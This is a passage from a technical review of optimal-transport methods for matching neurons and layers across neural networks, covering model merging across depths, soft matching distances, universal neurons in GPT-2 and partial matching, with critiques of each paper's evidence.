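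In their small example, the deeper network has hidden layers of 5, 4, 3 and 1 neurons, the shallower one has hidden layers of 3, 2 and 1, and the cost of a pair is the squared difference in width. Only the shallower network's 2-neuron layer has more than one possible match. Pairing it with the deeper network's 4-neuron layer has a cost of 4, and pairing it with the 3-neuron layer has a cost of 1, so it is matched to the 3-neuron layer. For real networks, the cost measures how much the two layers' activations differ.

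The deeper network still has an unmatched layer. Nguyen and colleagues either merge that layer into its neighbour or insert an extra layer into the shallower network. The inserted layer copies its input, and ReLU doesn't change the copy because the incoming activations are never negative. The method can then match neurons and average weights as before. However, inserting a layer means averaging a trained layer with one that only copies its input, which may distort the result. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned their merged residual networks.

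### Transport over neurons, then over layers

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, let a layer correspond to several others and impose no order. Their method solves two kinds of transport problem. Let network A have L_A layers and network B have L_B. For each layer l of A and each layer m of B, the method first matches neurons by their activations on the same inputs:

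C_lm = min_T Σ_ij T_ij (1 − ρ_ij),

where ρ_ij is the correlation between neuron i of layer l and neuron j of layer m. (This is a correlation-based form of the soft matching distance.) The results form a table of costs between layers. A second transport problem then finds the layer plan P that minimises

Σ_lm P_lm C_lm, with Σ_m P_lm = 1/L_A and Σ_l P_lm = 1/L_B.

Suppose A has two layers, B has three, and every layer has two neurons. If the correlation distances between A's first layer and B's second are 0.2 and 1.1 for one neuron and 0.9 and 0.4 for the other, the best match costs ½(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. Doing the same for all six pairs of layers might give these costs:

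| | B's layer 1 | B's layer 2 | B's layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A's layer 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each layer of A has mass 1/2 and each layer of B has mass 1/3. The cheapest plan is:

| | B's layer 1 | B's layer 2 | B's layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's layer 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A's layer 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Its cost is (1/3)(0.1 + 0.1) + (1/6)(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.18. The method predicts the activations in A's first layer by mixing the matched neurons of B's first two layers with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which come from multiplying the first row by L_A = 2.

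### What the balance rule imposes

The plan spreads each layer of A over two layers of B. Whatever the costs, it would have to use at least two, because a layer of A holds mass 1/2 and a layer of B can take at most 1/3. When two networks have the same depth, there is always an optimal plan that matches layers one to one. The spread is therefore due to the difference in depth, and the activations only affect which layers of B receive the mass from each layer of A.

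Under this rule, the plan also doesn't show when a layer has no counterpart. If B's second layer resembled neither layer of A, with a matching cost of 0.9 to each, the best plan would be the same and only the total cost would rise, from 0.18 to 0.37.

Requiring all mass to move, as Shah and Khosla do, can force bad matches between layers, as it does between neurons in layers of unequal width. If B's first two layers both resembled only A's first layer, A's second layer would still have to send them a third of its mass. Partial transport between layers would avoid this.

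### Language models of different depths

Shah and Khosla compared models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families on 2,552 sentences, averaging each neuron's activations over the tokens of a sentence. They computed the transport plans on 80% of the sentences and used them to predict activations on the rest. The score is the average correlation between a neuron's real and predicted activations. In the table, "shuffled layers" keeps the neuron matches but assigns the rows of the layer plan at random, and "best single layer" matches each layer independently to the one with the lowest transport cost.

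| Models | Two-level transport | Shuffled layers | Best single layer | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.737 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 | 0.694 |
| Llama 1B, Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3B, Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 | 0.784 |

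Two-level transport beat both other transport methods on every pair, but its lead over shuffled layers was only 0.01 to 0.05. Shuffled layers also beat the best single layer on four of the six pairs. Much of the advantage over single layers may therefore come from mixing several predictions, which tends to cancel their errors, rather than from choosing the right layers. Shuffling had a much larger effect when Shah and Khosla matched visual areas between two people's brain scans, lowering the score from 0.244 to 0.135.

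The layer plans were close to diagonal, with early layers matched to early layers and late layers to late ones. A score of 1 would mean that all the mass lies on the diagonal, and the language models' plans scored between 0.83 and 0.96. A plan that spread its mass evenly over all pairs of layers would score about 0.65, and four of the six single-layer matchings scored between 0.59 and 0.67. The order of the layers is evidence about the activations because the balance rule doesn't force it. A plan that reversed the layers would satisfy the rule equally well. But the plan doesn't show how much better this match is than the alternatives, because optimal transport picks the best match even if others are almost as good.

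When one layer of a shallow model spreads over several consecutive layers of a deeper one, Shah and Khosla take this as a sign that deeper models divide a computation into more steps. The balance rule weakens this conclusion. Llama 1B has 16 layers and Llama 3B has 28, so the rule forces each layer of the smaller model to spread over at least two layers of the larger one. The fact that these layers are consecutive is informative, but neighbouring layers of a transformer are similar anyway, because each only adds an update to the residual stream.

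Linear prediction, which can combine neurons with positive and negative weights, scored far higher than transport, so the models share much more information than matching individual neurons can recover. Rotations of the residual stream are one likely reason. On ten pairs of vision transformers, two-level transport averaged 0.37, slightly below the 0.40 of the best single layer. Fitting a rotation for each pair of layers raised these averages to 0.70 and 0.45, respectively. Shah and Khosla thought fitting these rotations required too much computation for their main language-model comparison.

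### Layer maps without the balance rule

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, MATCHA, to predict one language model's activations from another's. For each target layer, MATCHA takes a weighted mix of source layers and then applies a learned map from the source's neurons to the target's. The weights for each target layer add up to one, but the total weight given to each source layer is unconstrained.

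The evaluation covered 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 300 test prompts, a prediction succeeded if the predicted activations were closer to the target model's real activations on that prompt than to those on any other prompt. Random guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time.

| Method | Similar size (%) | Larger to smaller (%) | Smaller to larger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
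| Two-level transport | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Linear maps between layers at the same relative depth | 54.1 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| MATCHA, with each layer's partner fixed by relative depth | 72.7 | 75.7 | 68.6 |
| MATCHA, with learned layer weights | 83.3 | 84.7 | 80.8 |

Transport did poorly on this test but better on another, in which Sudakov and colleagues applied probes trained to detect hallucinations in one model to activations mapped from another model. Transport scored 0.64 to 0.65 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.59 to 0.61 for the linear maps and 0.66 to 0.69 for MATCHA.

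The learned layer maps were roughly in order of depth, and each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. This supports the pattern in Shah and Khosla's plans without relying on the balance rule. Using several layers may not explain all of MATCHA's lead over fixed partners, because its layer weights also change with the prompt, and versions with constant weights did significantly worse.

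### Carrying weights into a smaller model

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, used two-level transport to change a model's weights. The target models were mostly Llama models with about 1 billion parameters, adapted to a language or subject with little training data. The source models were larger general models, usually Llama 3 8B.

The method runs sample inputs through both models and computes the same correlation costs as Shah and Khosla, but it solves both levels with Sinkhorn's algorithm. For each weight matrix it needs one neuron plan for the inputs, T^in, and another for the outputs, T^out. It also computes one layer plan from each side and takes the square root of their product, entry by entry, as P. The new weights of target layer l are

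W_l^new = W_l^A + α K_l ∘ ( Σ_m P_lm T_lm^out W_m^B (T_lm^in)^T − W_l^A ),

where A is the target, B is the source, α is now the mixing proportion and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. K_l contains ones for the selected neurons and zeros elsewhere. By default, the method selects the 128 neurons with the highest average absolute activation for each weight matrix and leaves the rest unchanged. Values of α between about 0.05 and 0.15 worked best.

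Read from right to left, the product inside the sum maps the target's activations onto the source's neurons, applies the source's weights and maps the result back. Cui and colleagues prove that carrying over the weights is equivalent to these three steps. But the equivalence follows from the rules of matrix multiplication and holds for any matrices, including random ones, so it doesn't show that the plans match the right neurons.

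An optional last stage freezes the transported part and trains the target's original weights. The freeze is meant to keep training from overwriting what came from the source, but it gives little protection, because the model uses only the sum of the two parts and changing the original weights can produce any sum. Without weight decay, training this way is the same as ordinary fine-tuning from the merged weights.

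### The scale of the transported weights

The published formula has a scaling problem. Each row of a neuron plan sums to 1/n, where n is the number of target neurons, and each row of a layer plan sums to 1/L_A. Shah and Khosla multiply by L_A when they predict activations, and any remaining scale factor doesn't affect their correlation score. Weights must have the correct scale, but Cui and colleagues mention no such correction.

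When a network is merged with an exact copy of itself, the formula should return the original weights. With perfect plans, each neuron plan is the identity matrix divided by n and the layer plan is the identity divided by L_A, so the transported part is W/(n² L_A). This is an eighth of the correct size for two layers of two neurons, and about 67 million times too small for a 16-layer model with 2,048 inputs and outputs per matrix.

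Taken literally, the formula with α = 0.1 therefore only shrinks the selected neurons' weights by 10%. For the training stage, Cui and colleagues write the merge differently, adding the transported part without subtracting W_l^A, which would leave the model almost unchanged. Multiplying T^out by the number of target neurons, T^in by the number of source neurons and P by L_A would make the formula pass the copy test. The released code may include such a correction, but without it the results would not measure a transfer from the source.

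### Gains before and after training

The table gives average scores in per cent for each language or subject.

| Target | Original | Merged, no training | Merged and trained | Gain before training | Further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 41.7 | 44.5 | 46.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Indonesian | 38.4 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cantonese | 25.3 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Thai | 41.0 | 45.0 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
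| Finance | 32.0 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Medicine | 46.3 | 46.2 | 47.9 | −0.1 | 1.6 |

The gain before training is clearest in Malay, where all five groups of subjects improved. The Thai gain before training came entirely from mathematics problems, where the score rose from 50% to 64%. The Thai general knowledge score fell by two points, and causal reasoning did not change. On the Cantonese test, which has four answers per question, the original model did no better than guessing and the merged one only slightly better. In medicine, the merge made a difference only after training.

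The gains after training need a comparison with the original model trained on the same data. Cui and colleagues ran that comparison, and also tried distillation, but they published the results only as normalised plots. Their merged and trained models came first in every domain, but the plots don't show by how many percentage points.

An experiment with different source models suggests that the source contributed little. Merging and training with a 1-billion-parameter source, no larger than the target, raised the average on the Malay test by 4.1 points. An 8-billion-parameter source raised it by 4.8 points, and a 32-billion-parameter source by 5.2. Most of the improvement therefore did not require a larger model's knowledge, and ordinary fine-tuning could explain much of it.

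Cui and colleagues did not report a control with random or shuffled plans. They show that a few neuron pairs carry much of the transported mass, but a plan can be concentrated without being correct. Merging with shuffled plans, or shrinking the same 128 neurons without a source network, would test whether the matches matter.

### Small gains without any alignment

A related experiment shows why these controls matter. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) cut a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the shape of the 3-billion-parameter one by keeping the first rows and columns of each matrix and deleting the extra layers. They then mixed 1–5% of these weights into the smaller model without matching any neurons.

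The smaller model's average over 16 benchmarks rose from 54.6% to 55.5% at the best single proportion. (The headline figure of 57.2% picks the best proportion separately for each benchmark.) On six of the benchmarks, Fan and colleagues compared a 2% mixture with two controls:

| Benchmark | Original (%) | Weights rescaled (%) | Noise added (%) | 2% of the larger model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65.7 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
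| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| MNLI (textual inference) | 46.0 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 49.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 75.8 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| RTE (textual inference) | 64.3 | 65.3 | 65.7 | 72.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.0 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 45.1 |

Random noise alone produced about half of the gain in mathematics. The larger model's weights did better than noise on all six benchmarks, though often by very little. On a second programming benchmark, the same mixture lowered the score from 43.9% to 36.7%. A gain of a few points after mixing in a little of another model is therefore not evidence that a method matched the right neurons.

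When Fan and colleagues merged a truncated 32-billion-parameter model into a 14-billion-parameter one, the mathematics score fell as the proportion of the larger model increased, from 87.8% to 81.7% at 10%, 21.8% at 20% and 0.8% at 50%. A small proportion keeps the merged weights close to those of a working model, but an equal average works only if the two networks are compatible.

### Merging across model families

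Models from different families can differ in tokenizer and layer design as well as depth and width. Cui and colleagues report gains on the Malay and Indonesian tests with either a Llama or a Qwen source model, but they measured these gains after training and report no control with a shuffled transport plan. Crisostomi considers merging large models with different architectures a largely unsolved problem.

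Other researchers replace the transport plan with a trained network. *LS-Merge* (2026) compresses the weights of different language models into a shared learned space, merges them there and converts the result back into weights. In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider direct averaging across Llama, Qwen and Mistral ill-posed because the models' weights share neither a layout nor coordinates. They instead transfer adapters, small sets of additional weights that specialise a model for a task. Their method pairs layers by counting back from the output and trains a network to convert Qwen adapters into changes to a Llama adapter.

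On six tasks that involve extracting information from text, the converted adapters averaged 71.4 out of 100, compared with 63.2 for a distillation method and 78.4 for Llama models trained directly on each task. The conversion requires training on examples from the tasks, so it is not one-shot merging.

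## Comparing learned features with transport distances

Merging uses a transport plan to build a new network, but the plan also gives a transport distance between two layers. When this distance is small, the neurons of one layer can be matched with neurons in the other that respond to their inputs in similar ways. Researchers use the distance to study whether separately trained networks learn the same features, without changing any weights.

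### The soft matching distance

The soft matching distance of Khosla and Williams is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of neurons, each described by its activations on the same inputs:

d(X, Y) = √( min_T Σ_ij T_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖² ),

where x_i and y_j are the activations of neurons i and j, and T is a transport plan. For two layers of n neurons, it equals the distance after the best one-to-one matching, divided by √n.

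They also define a correlation score, which is easier to read. It subtracts each neuron's mean activation and scales what is left to length one, so that multiplying two neurons' activations and adding up the products gives their correlation ρ_ij. The score is

s(X, Y) = max_T Σ_ij T_ij ρ_ij.

With equal widths, this is the average correlation between matched neurons. For activations scaled in this way, ‖x_i − y_j‖² = 2 − 2ρ_ij, so d² = 2 − 2s and the same plan minimizes the distance and maximizes the score. Khosla and Williams describe the score as lying between 0 and 1, but it can be negative, for example if each layer has one neuron and the two neurons respond in opposite ways.

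In the two-neuron example, networks A and B have a correlation score of 1 because each neuron of B is a rescaled copy of a neuron of A, and correlation does not depend on scale.

### Measures that ignore rotations

Most established measures of similarity between networks disregard individual neurons. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best rotation of one layer's activations onto the other's. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs each layer treats as similar. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of neurons in one layer that correlate with weighted sums in the other. The measures differ in which changes to a layer they ignore:

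| Measure | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|
| Soft matching | Reordering the neurons |
| Procrustes distance and CKA | Reordering, rotating or reflecting the layer, or rescaling all of it by one factor |
| CCA and linear regression | Nearly any invertible linear change |

Khosla and Williams illustrate the difference with the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many of its 64 filters detect edges at particular angles. After a random rotation, each new filter is a mixture of the old ones, and hardly any look like edge detectors. Procrustes, CKA and CCA treat the two sets of filters as equivalent, while soft matching distinguishes them.

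Which kind of measure is better depends on the purpose. The next layer's weights can undo any rotation of a layer's activations, so the rotated activations still hold the same information. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) therefore computes soft matching, Procrustes and linear regression side by side. A high regression score with a low soft matching score would mean that two layers share information but spread it over their neurons differently.

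The choice of measure can also change the ranking of networks. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with scans of the human visual system. Convolutional networks and transformers scored about equally under linear regression, but under soft matching the convolutional networks were closer to the brain region involved in recognising objects. Part of that gap may arise because soft matching penalises rotations of the transformers' residual streams that don't affect the network's function.

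### Best partners and wide layers

A simpler way to compare neurons is to pair each one with the most similar neuron in the other network and average the correlations. Several neurons may then share a partner, and some neurons in the other network may have none. Khosla and Williams use three small networks to show how this can go wrong. X and Y have three neurons each, and no neuron in X resembles any neuron in Y. Z has six neurons, a copy of each neuron in X and Y.

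| Pair | Best-partner score | Soft matching score | Soft matching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| X and Z | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y and Z | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under best-partner matching, X and Y both look identical to Z, even though they have nothing in common with each other. Wide layers cause this problem because they are likely to contain a good partner for almost any neuron. The score also depends on the direction of the comparison. It is 0.5 when matching from Z to X, because only half of Z's neurons have a partner in X.

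Soft matching avoids this because it must use all of Z's neurons. Each neuron in X has mass 1/3 and its copy in Z can receive only 1/6, so half of X's mass goes to neurons that X lacks. The distances also satisfy the triangle inequality, since the distances from X to Z and from Z to Y add up to 2, more than the direct distance of 1.41 from X to Y. With a distance based on best partners, the same two steps would add up to 0.

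### Rotating a layer's coordinates

Khosla and Williams's arbitrary basis hypothesis is that two networks learn the same information but distribute it over their neurons arbitrarily. If so, rotating one network's coordinates should not change how well single neurons match. Their convergent basis hypothesis is that networks tend to learn the same neurons, in which case rotation should make the match worse.

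A layer of two neurons with uncorrelated activations of equal variance has a soft matching score of cos θ with a copy of itself rotated by an angle θ, for angles up to 90 degrees. The score falls from 1 with no rotation to 0.71 at 45 degrees, while the Procrustes distance is zero at every angle.

Khosla and Williams gradually applied a random rotation Q to early and late layers of convolutional image classifiers, using fractional powers Q^α with α rising from 0 to 1. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, whether the two networks differed in their random starting weights, their architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or their training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The neurons of separately trained networks therefore match better than chance, even in late layers.

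The rotated layer is a useful baseline because some neurons will resemble each other by chance. But a drop in the average score could come from a minority of well-matched neurons. The test therefore provides evidence that neurons tend to converge, but little evidence about how many do.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues later found the same tendency more widely in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025). They report consistent axes between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also found that these axes have practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons.

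### Why networks might settle on the same neurons

The likely cause is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports direct evidence that activation functions create preferred directions, though these need not align with individual neurons.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives conditions under which neurons in two networks must match. Suppose one reversible linear map turns the weighted sums in a layer of network A into those of network B, and another does the same for the next layer. Between the two layers, each ReLU neuron's output bends at the inputs where its weighted sum crosses zero. A reversible linear map can neither create nor remove a bend, so the bends must occur at the same inputs in both networks. Each neuron in A that is used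 for the task therefore has a counterpart in B whose weighted sum is a multiple of its own.

The function r(x1) − r(x2) from the two-neuron example bends along the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees before applying ReLU would move the bends to the diagonals, and no choice of outgoing weights could move them back.

If solving a task requires at least m active nonlinear neurons in a layer of d, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of A's neurons match. For a task that requires 300 neurons in a layer of 512, at least about 59% match. Another theorem assumes only that two networks agree up to a linear map at the end. If the networks are minimal (they have no redundant neurons), the match extends back through the earlier layers, except for a set of weights that has probability zero when weights are drawn from any smooth probability distribution.

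Whether these conditions hold in practice is an open question. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that real networks may not be minimal and that training might favour the exceptional weights. The earlier experiments with pruning and merging neurons inside one network suggest that many networks have redundant neurons. Nobody knows m for a realistic task. For transformers, the theory predicts that feed-forward neurons and attention heads will match, but that the residual stream will have no preferred coordinates.

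### Leaving some neurons unmatched

*Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) applies partial transport to soft matching. The method matches only a share s of the mass, so noisy neurons can stay unmatched.

Kapoor and colleagues tested partial matching on simulated layers with known answers. A reference layer X had 100 neurons. Candidate Y_a contained counterparts of all 100, plus 60 neurons of noise. Candidate Y_b had 100 neurons, of which 80 had counterparts in X. Ordinary soft matching scored Y_b higher (0.42, against 0.34 for Y_a), while partial matching scored Y_a higher (0.72, against 0.65 for Y_b). Kapoor and colleagues count Y_a as the correct answer because it contains everything in X, but ranking Y_b higher is not wrong if the question is what proportion of the two layers agrees.

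To choose s, Kapoor and colleagues compute the transport cost for a range of values and pick the elbow of the curve, where the cost starts to rise sharply. In another simulation, 100 of the 120 neurons in one layer and 100 of the 190 in the other had true partners. The elbow was at s = 0.53, the largest share that correct matches could fill, because the 100 partners in the wider layer hold only 100/190 of its mass. So s can differ from the fraction of neurons with a partner, which was 83% in the narrower layer. Picking the elbow also becomes unreliable if the curve is smooth, which could easily happen in trained networks, where the quality of the matches seems to vary gradually.

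Partial matching doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so it loses the protection that the inequality gives against wide layers. In the three-network example, setting s = 0.5 matches X perfectly to its copies in Z and leaves the rest of Z unmatched. The same is true of Y, so X and Y are both at distance zero from Z although they share no features. A higher average correlation at a smaller s is also not, by itself, evidence of greater similarity, because dropping the worst matches never lowers the average.

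Matches between brain scans can be checked against known anatomy. Kapoor and colleagues pooled the measurement points from two visual areas in each of two people and measured precision, the share of matches that joined the same area in both. Partial matching raised precision by one percentage point or less for ten of the fifteen pairs of areas, and by 5.5 to 13.8 points for the other five. The largest gain came from using only 42% of the points. Simply excluding points with unreliable responses did better than partial matching on eight of the fifteen pairs.

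The test on artificial networks compared two ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. Rotating one network lowered the score at every value of s and in every convolutional layer. The comparison is fair because the method can choose new pairs after the rotation. The score fell even among the best-matched neurons, which shows that the preference for particular axes is not an artefact of averaging over many poorly matched ones.

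### From matched neurons to shared features

A transport plan may match a neuron in one network to a highly correlated neuron in another. Concluding that the networks share a feature and use it in the same way requires three assumptions: neurons are the right units to compare, neurons with similar activations represent the same feature, and a feature found in both networks has the same causal role in each. Each assumption can fail independently, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

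### Are neurons the right units?

Researchers questioned neuron-by-neuron comparison from the start. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used the title phrase to describe networks that learn similar features, either in individual neurons or in groups of neurons that span similar low-dimensional spaces. They tried matching neurons one to one, predicting one neuron from a few others, and clustering neurons to match groups with groups. Later researchers cite this work as evidence that networks learn the same spaces but not the same axes.

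*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reported more negative results. It searched for small groups of neurons that matched between networks and found almost none, in layers near the input or the output. Layers near the output were similar overall, but the paper attributes this to their shared task of producing the right output.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran the test on GPT-2 mentioned at the beginning. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens in five models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron i of the first model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the others, and subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's neurons:

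excess_i = average over the other models of ( max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ′_ij ),

where ρ′ is the correlation after rotation. This is best-partner matching, but the rotated baseline removes much of the advantage of having many candidates. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

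The threshold is arbitrary, and the share depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the test during the training of GPT-2 small, using 5 million tokens and comparing two models at a time:

| Excess correlation required | After 25% of training | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
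| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the universal neurons were already present after a quarter of training, and over 80% of them still counted as universal at later checkpoints. But at every threshold, the large majority of neurons had no close counterpart.

These results do not contradict the rotation tests on image classifiers, which measured average similarity and not the share of neurons above a high threshold. They do suggest that the conditions of the contravariance theory fail in GPT-2, at least as an exact description. If the theory applied fully, every neuron that the task uses would have a matching neuron in the other models. (GPT-2 uses GELU activation functions, whereas the main theorems are for ReLU and a smooth relative of it.)

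A low share of matching neurons is weak evidence against shared features, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron in one model responds to legal text and French. In a second model, one neuron responds to legal text and computer code, and another responds to French and poetry. If the four features are uncorrelated and equally strong, the first model's neuron has a correlation of only 0.5 with each of those two. It would not count as matching, even though the second model has both of its features.

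Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be more likely than other neurons to represent a single feature, and their measurements fit this. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as a detector for one rare thing would be. The activity of other neurons varied around an average much like random noise, as a sum of many small influences would.

Directions that combine several neurons may be better units of comparison than single neurons. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 such directions in image networks and found some that recur across architectures and training objectives. For language models, researchers often use sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of learned directions, only a few of which are active on any one input. Each direction is a candidate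 feature, and soft matching can compare two sets of features the same way it compares two sets of neurons. According to Nandan and colleagues, Lan and co-workers found significant alignment between autoencoder features from different language models.

However, autoencoders also start from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. A mismatch between the features of two language models might therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the models, so using autoencoders doesn't remove the problem of choosing units. Training two autoencoders on one model and matching their features gives a baseline for how much agreement to expect.

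### Do similar activations mean the same feature?

A transport plan is a table of numbers that pairs neurons, but it does not show what those neurons respond to. Gurnee and colleagues had to inspect their universal neurons by other means to learn what activated them. Some were active on words starting with a particular letter, one when the previous token contained a comma, and one in medical text.

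A poor choice of inputs can also hide a difference in what two neurons detect. If boats and water always appear together in the sample, a neuron for one will look like a neuron for the other. Constructing new inputs can help separate them. Kapoor and colleagues selected neurons from their two ResNet18 networks and generated the image that most strongly activates each one. The images were nearly identical across networks for neurons in the best-matched 10%, but differed for those in the worst-matched 10%. This is good evidence that close matches can reflect the same visual pattern, though it rests on visual inspection of examples, and these images don't show what else each neuron responds to.

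Another weakness of correlation is that it mostly reflects whatever varies most. Suppose two neurons have activations e + 0.3h and e − 0.3h, where e and h are uncorrelated features with equal variance. Their correlation is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or 0.83, so a matching method would readily pair them even though they respond to h in opposite ways.

*Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which this imbalance arises in training. Researchers trained small networks to report two things about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy task was to copy a single entry, and the hard one was to decide whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature explained over half of the variance in the activations and the hard feature about 5%. Even neurons that carried information about the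 hard feature usually responded more to the easy one.

This distorted comparisons between networks. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Networks trained only on hard tasks could look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. The experiments used representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares the distances between inputs. Soft matching probably has the same bias, because it also gives most weight to differences that account for much of the variance.

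### Does a shared feature play the same causal role?

A neuron's activations don't depend on its outgoing weights, so soft matching can't detect differences in how the neuron affects the output. The hidden layers of r(x1) − r(x2) and r(x1) + r(x2) are at distance zero, but at the input (2, 1) the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 3.

Learning what a neuron does requires looking at its outgoing weights or intervening on it, and Gurnee and colleagues did both. From the weights, they identified neurons in late layers that each make a particular set of tokens more or less likely, such as one that suppresses numbers between 1700 and 2050. They confirmed by changing activations that other neurons switch attention heads off or make the model more or less certain about the next token. These kinds of roles recur across models, which is better evidence for shared mechanisms than correlated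 activations alone.

Nandan and colleagues found that setting the output of all universal neurons to zero substantially changed the model's predictions, whereas removing non-universal neurons had little effect. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

There are two reasons for caution. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing them would probably do more damage whether or not they have counterparts in other models. A control group of non-universal neurons with equally large weights would separate the effect of universality from that of weight size. The control result is also hard to accept as described, because Nandan and colleagues write that they removed all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, and it would be remarkable if a language model hardly needed them.

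Even without these problems, removing a neuron shows only that it matters to its own network, not that its counterpart does the same job. The GPT-2 removal experiments did not test this directly, which would mean either making the same change to both matched neurons and checking whether the two networks' outputs change in the same way, or moving one neuron's activations into the other network.

Conversely, a large transport distance does not prove that two systems compute different things, because networks can do the same computation with activations that do not match. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example, though trained networks have no need to encrypt anything. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The steps correspond exactly to those of the ordinary calculation, but the stored values look unrelated.

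### Grouping layers into sub-networks

Transport can also compare layers within a single network, to find where one stage of a computation ends and another begins. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) does this using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, with inputs rather than neurons as the points. The method finds the matching of inputs between two layers that best preserves the distances between the inputs' activations. A group of layers with small Gromov–Wasserstein distances between them is a candidate sub-network.

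The Gromov–Wasserstein distance can match any input to any other, so it discards the researcher's knowledge of which input produced each activation. For example, given pictures of a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors, one layer might group them into two tight pairs by animal, and another into two equally tight pairs by setting. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance between these layers is zero, although they group the pictures by different properties. CKA would detect the difference because it keeps each input paired with itself.

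Gao and colleagues tested the method on a network whose intermediate results they had fixed in advance, not on circuits that other researchers had already traced in trained language models. The task was to add two numbers modulo 59, add the second number to the result modulo 31, and add it again modulo 17. They trained a three-block transformer one block at a time, so that the first block produced the first result and the second block the second.

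They then measured the distance from each intermediate result to the activations at 93 places in the network. The first result was closest to the output of the first block (0.02) and the second to the output of the second block (0.03), which are the correct places. The location of the final answer was less clear, since nine places were about equally close to it, including the output of the second block.

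This check used the known intermediate results as targets, although the method is meant for cases where they are unknown. Without targets, the 93 places fell into roughly three groups based on the distances between them, and Gao and colleagues note that this equals the number of steps. But the groups don't match the blocks of 31 places each. For example, places 20 to 44 resembled places 52 to 72, and places 12 to 19 resembled places 45 to 51. The number of groups is therefore weak support for the method.

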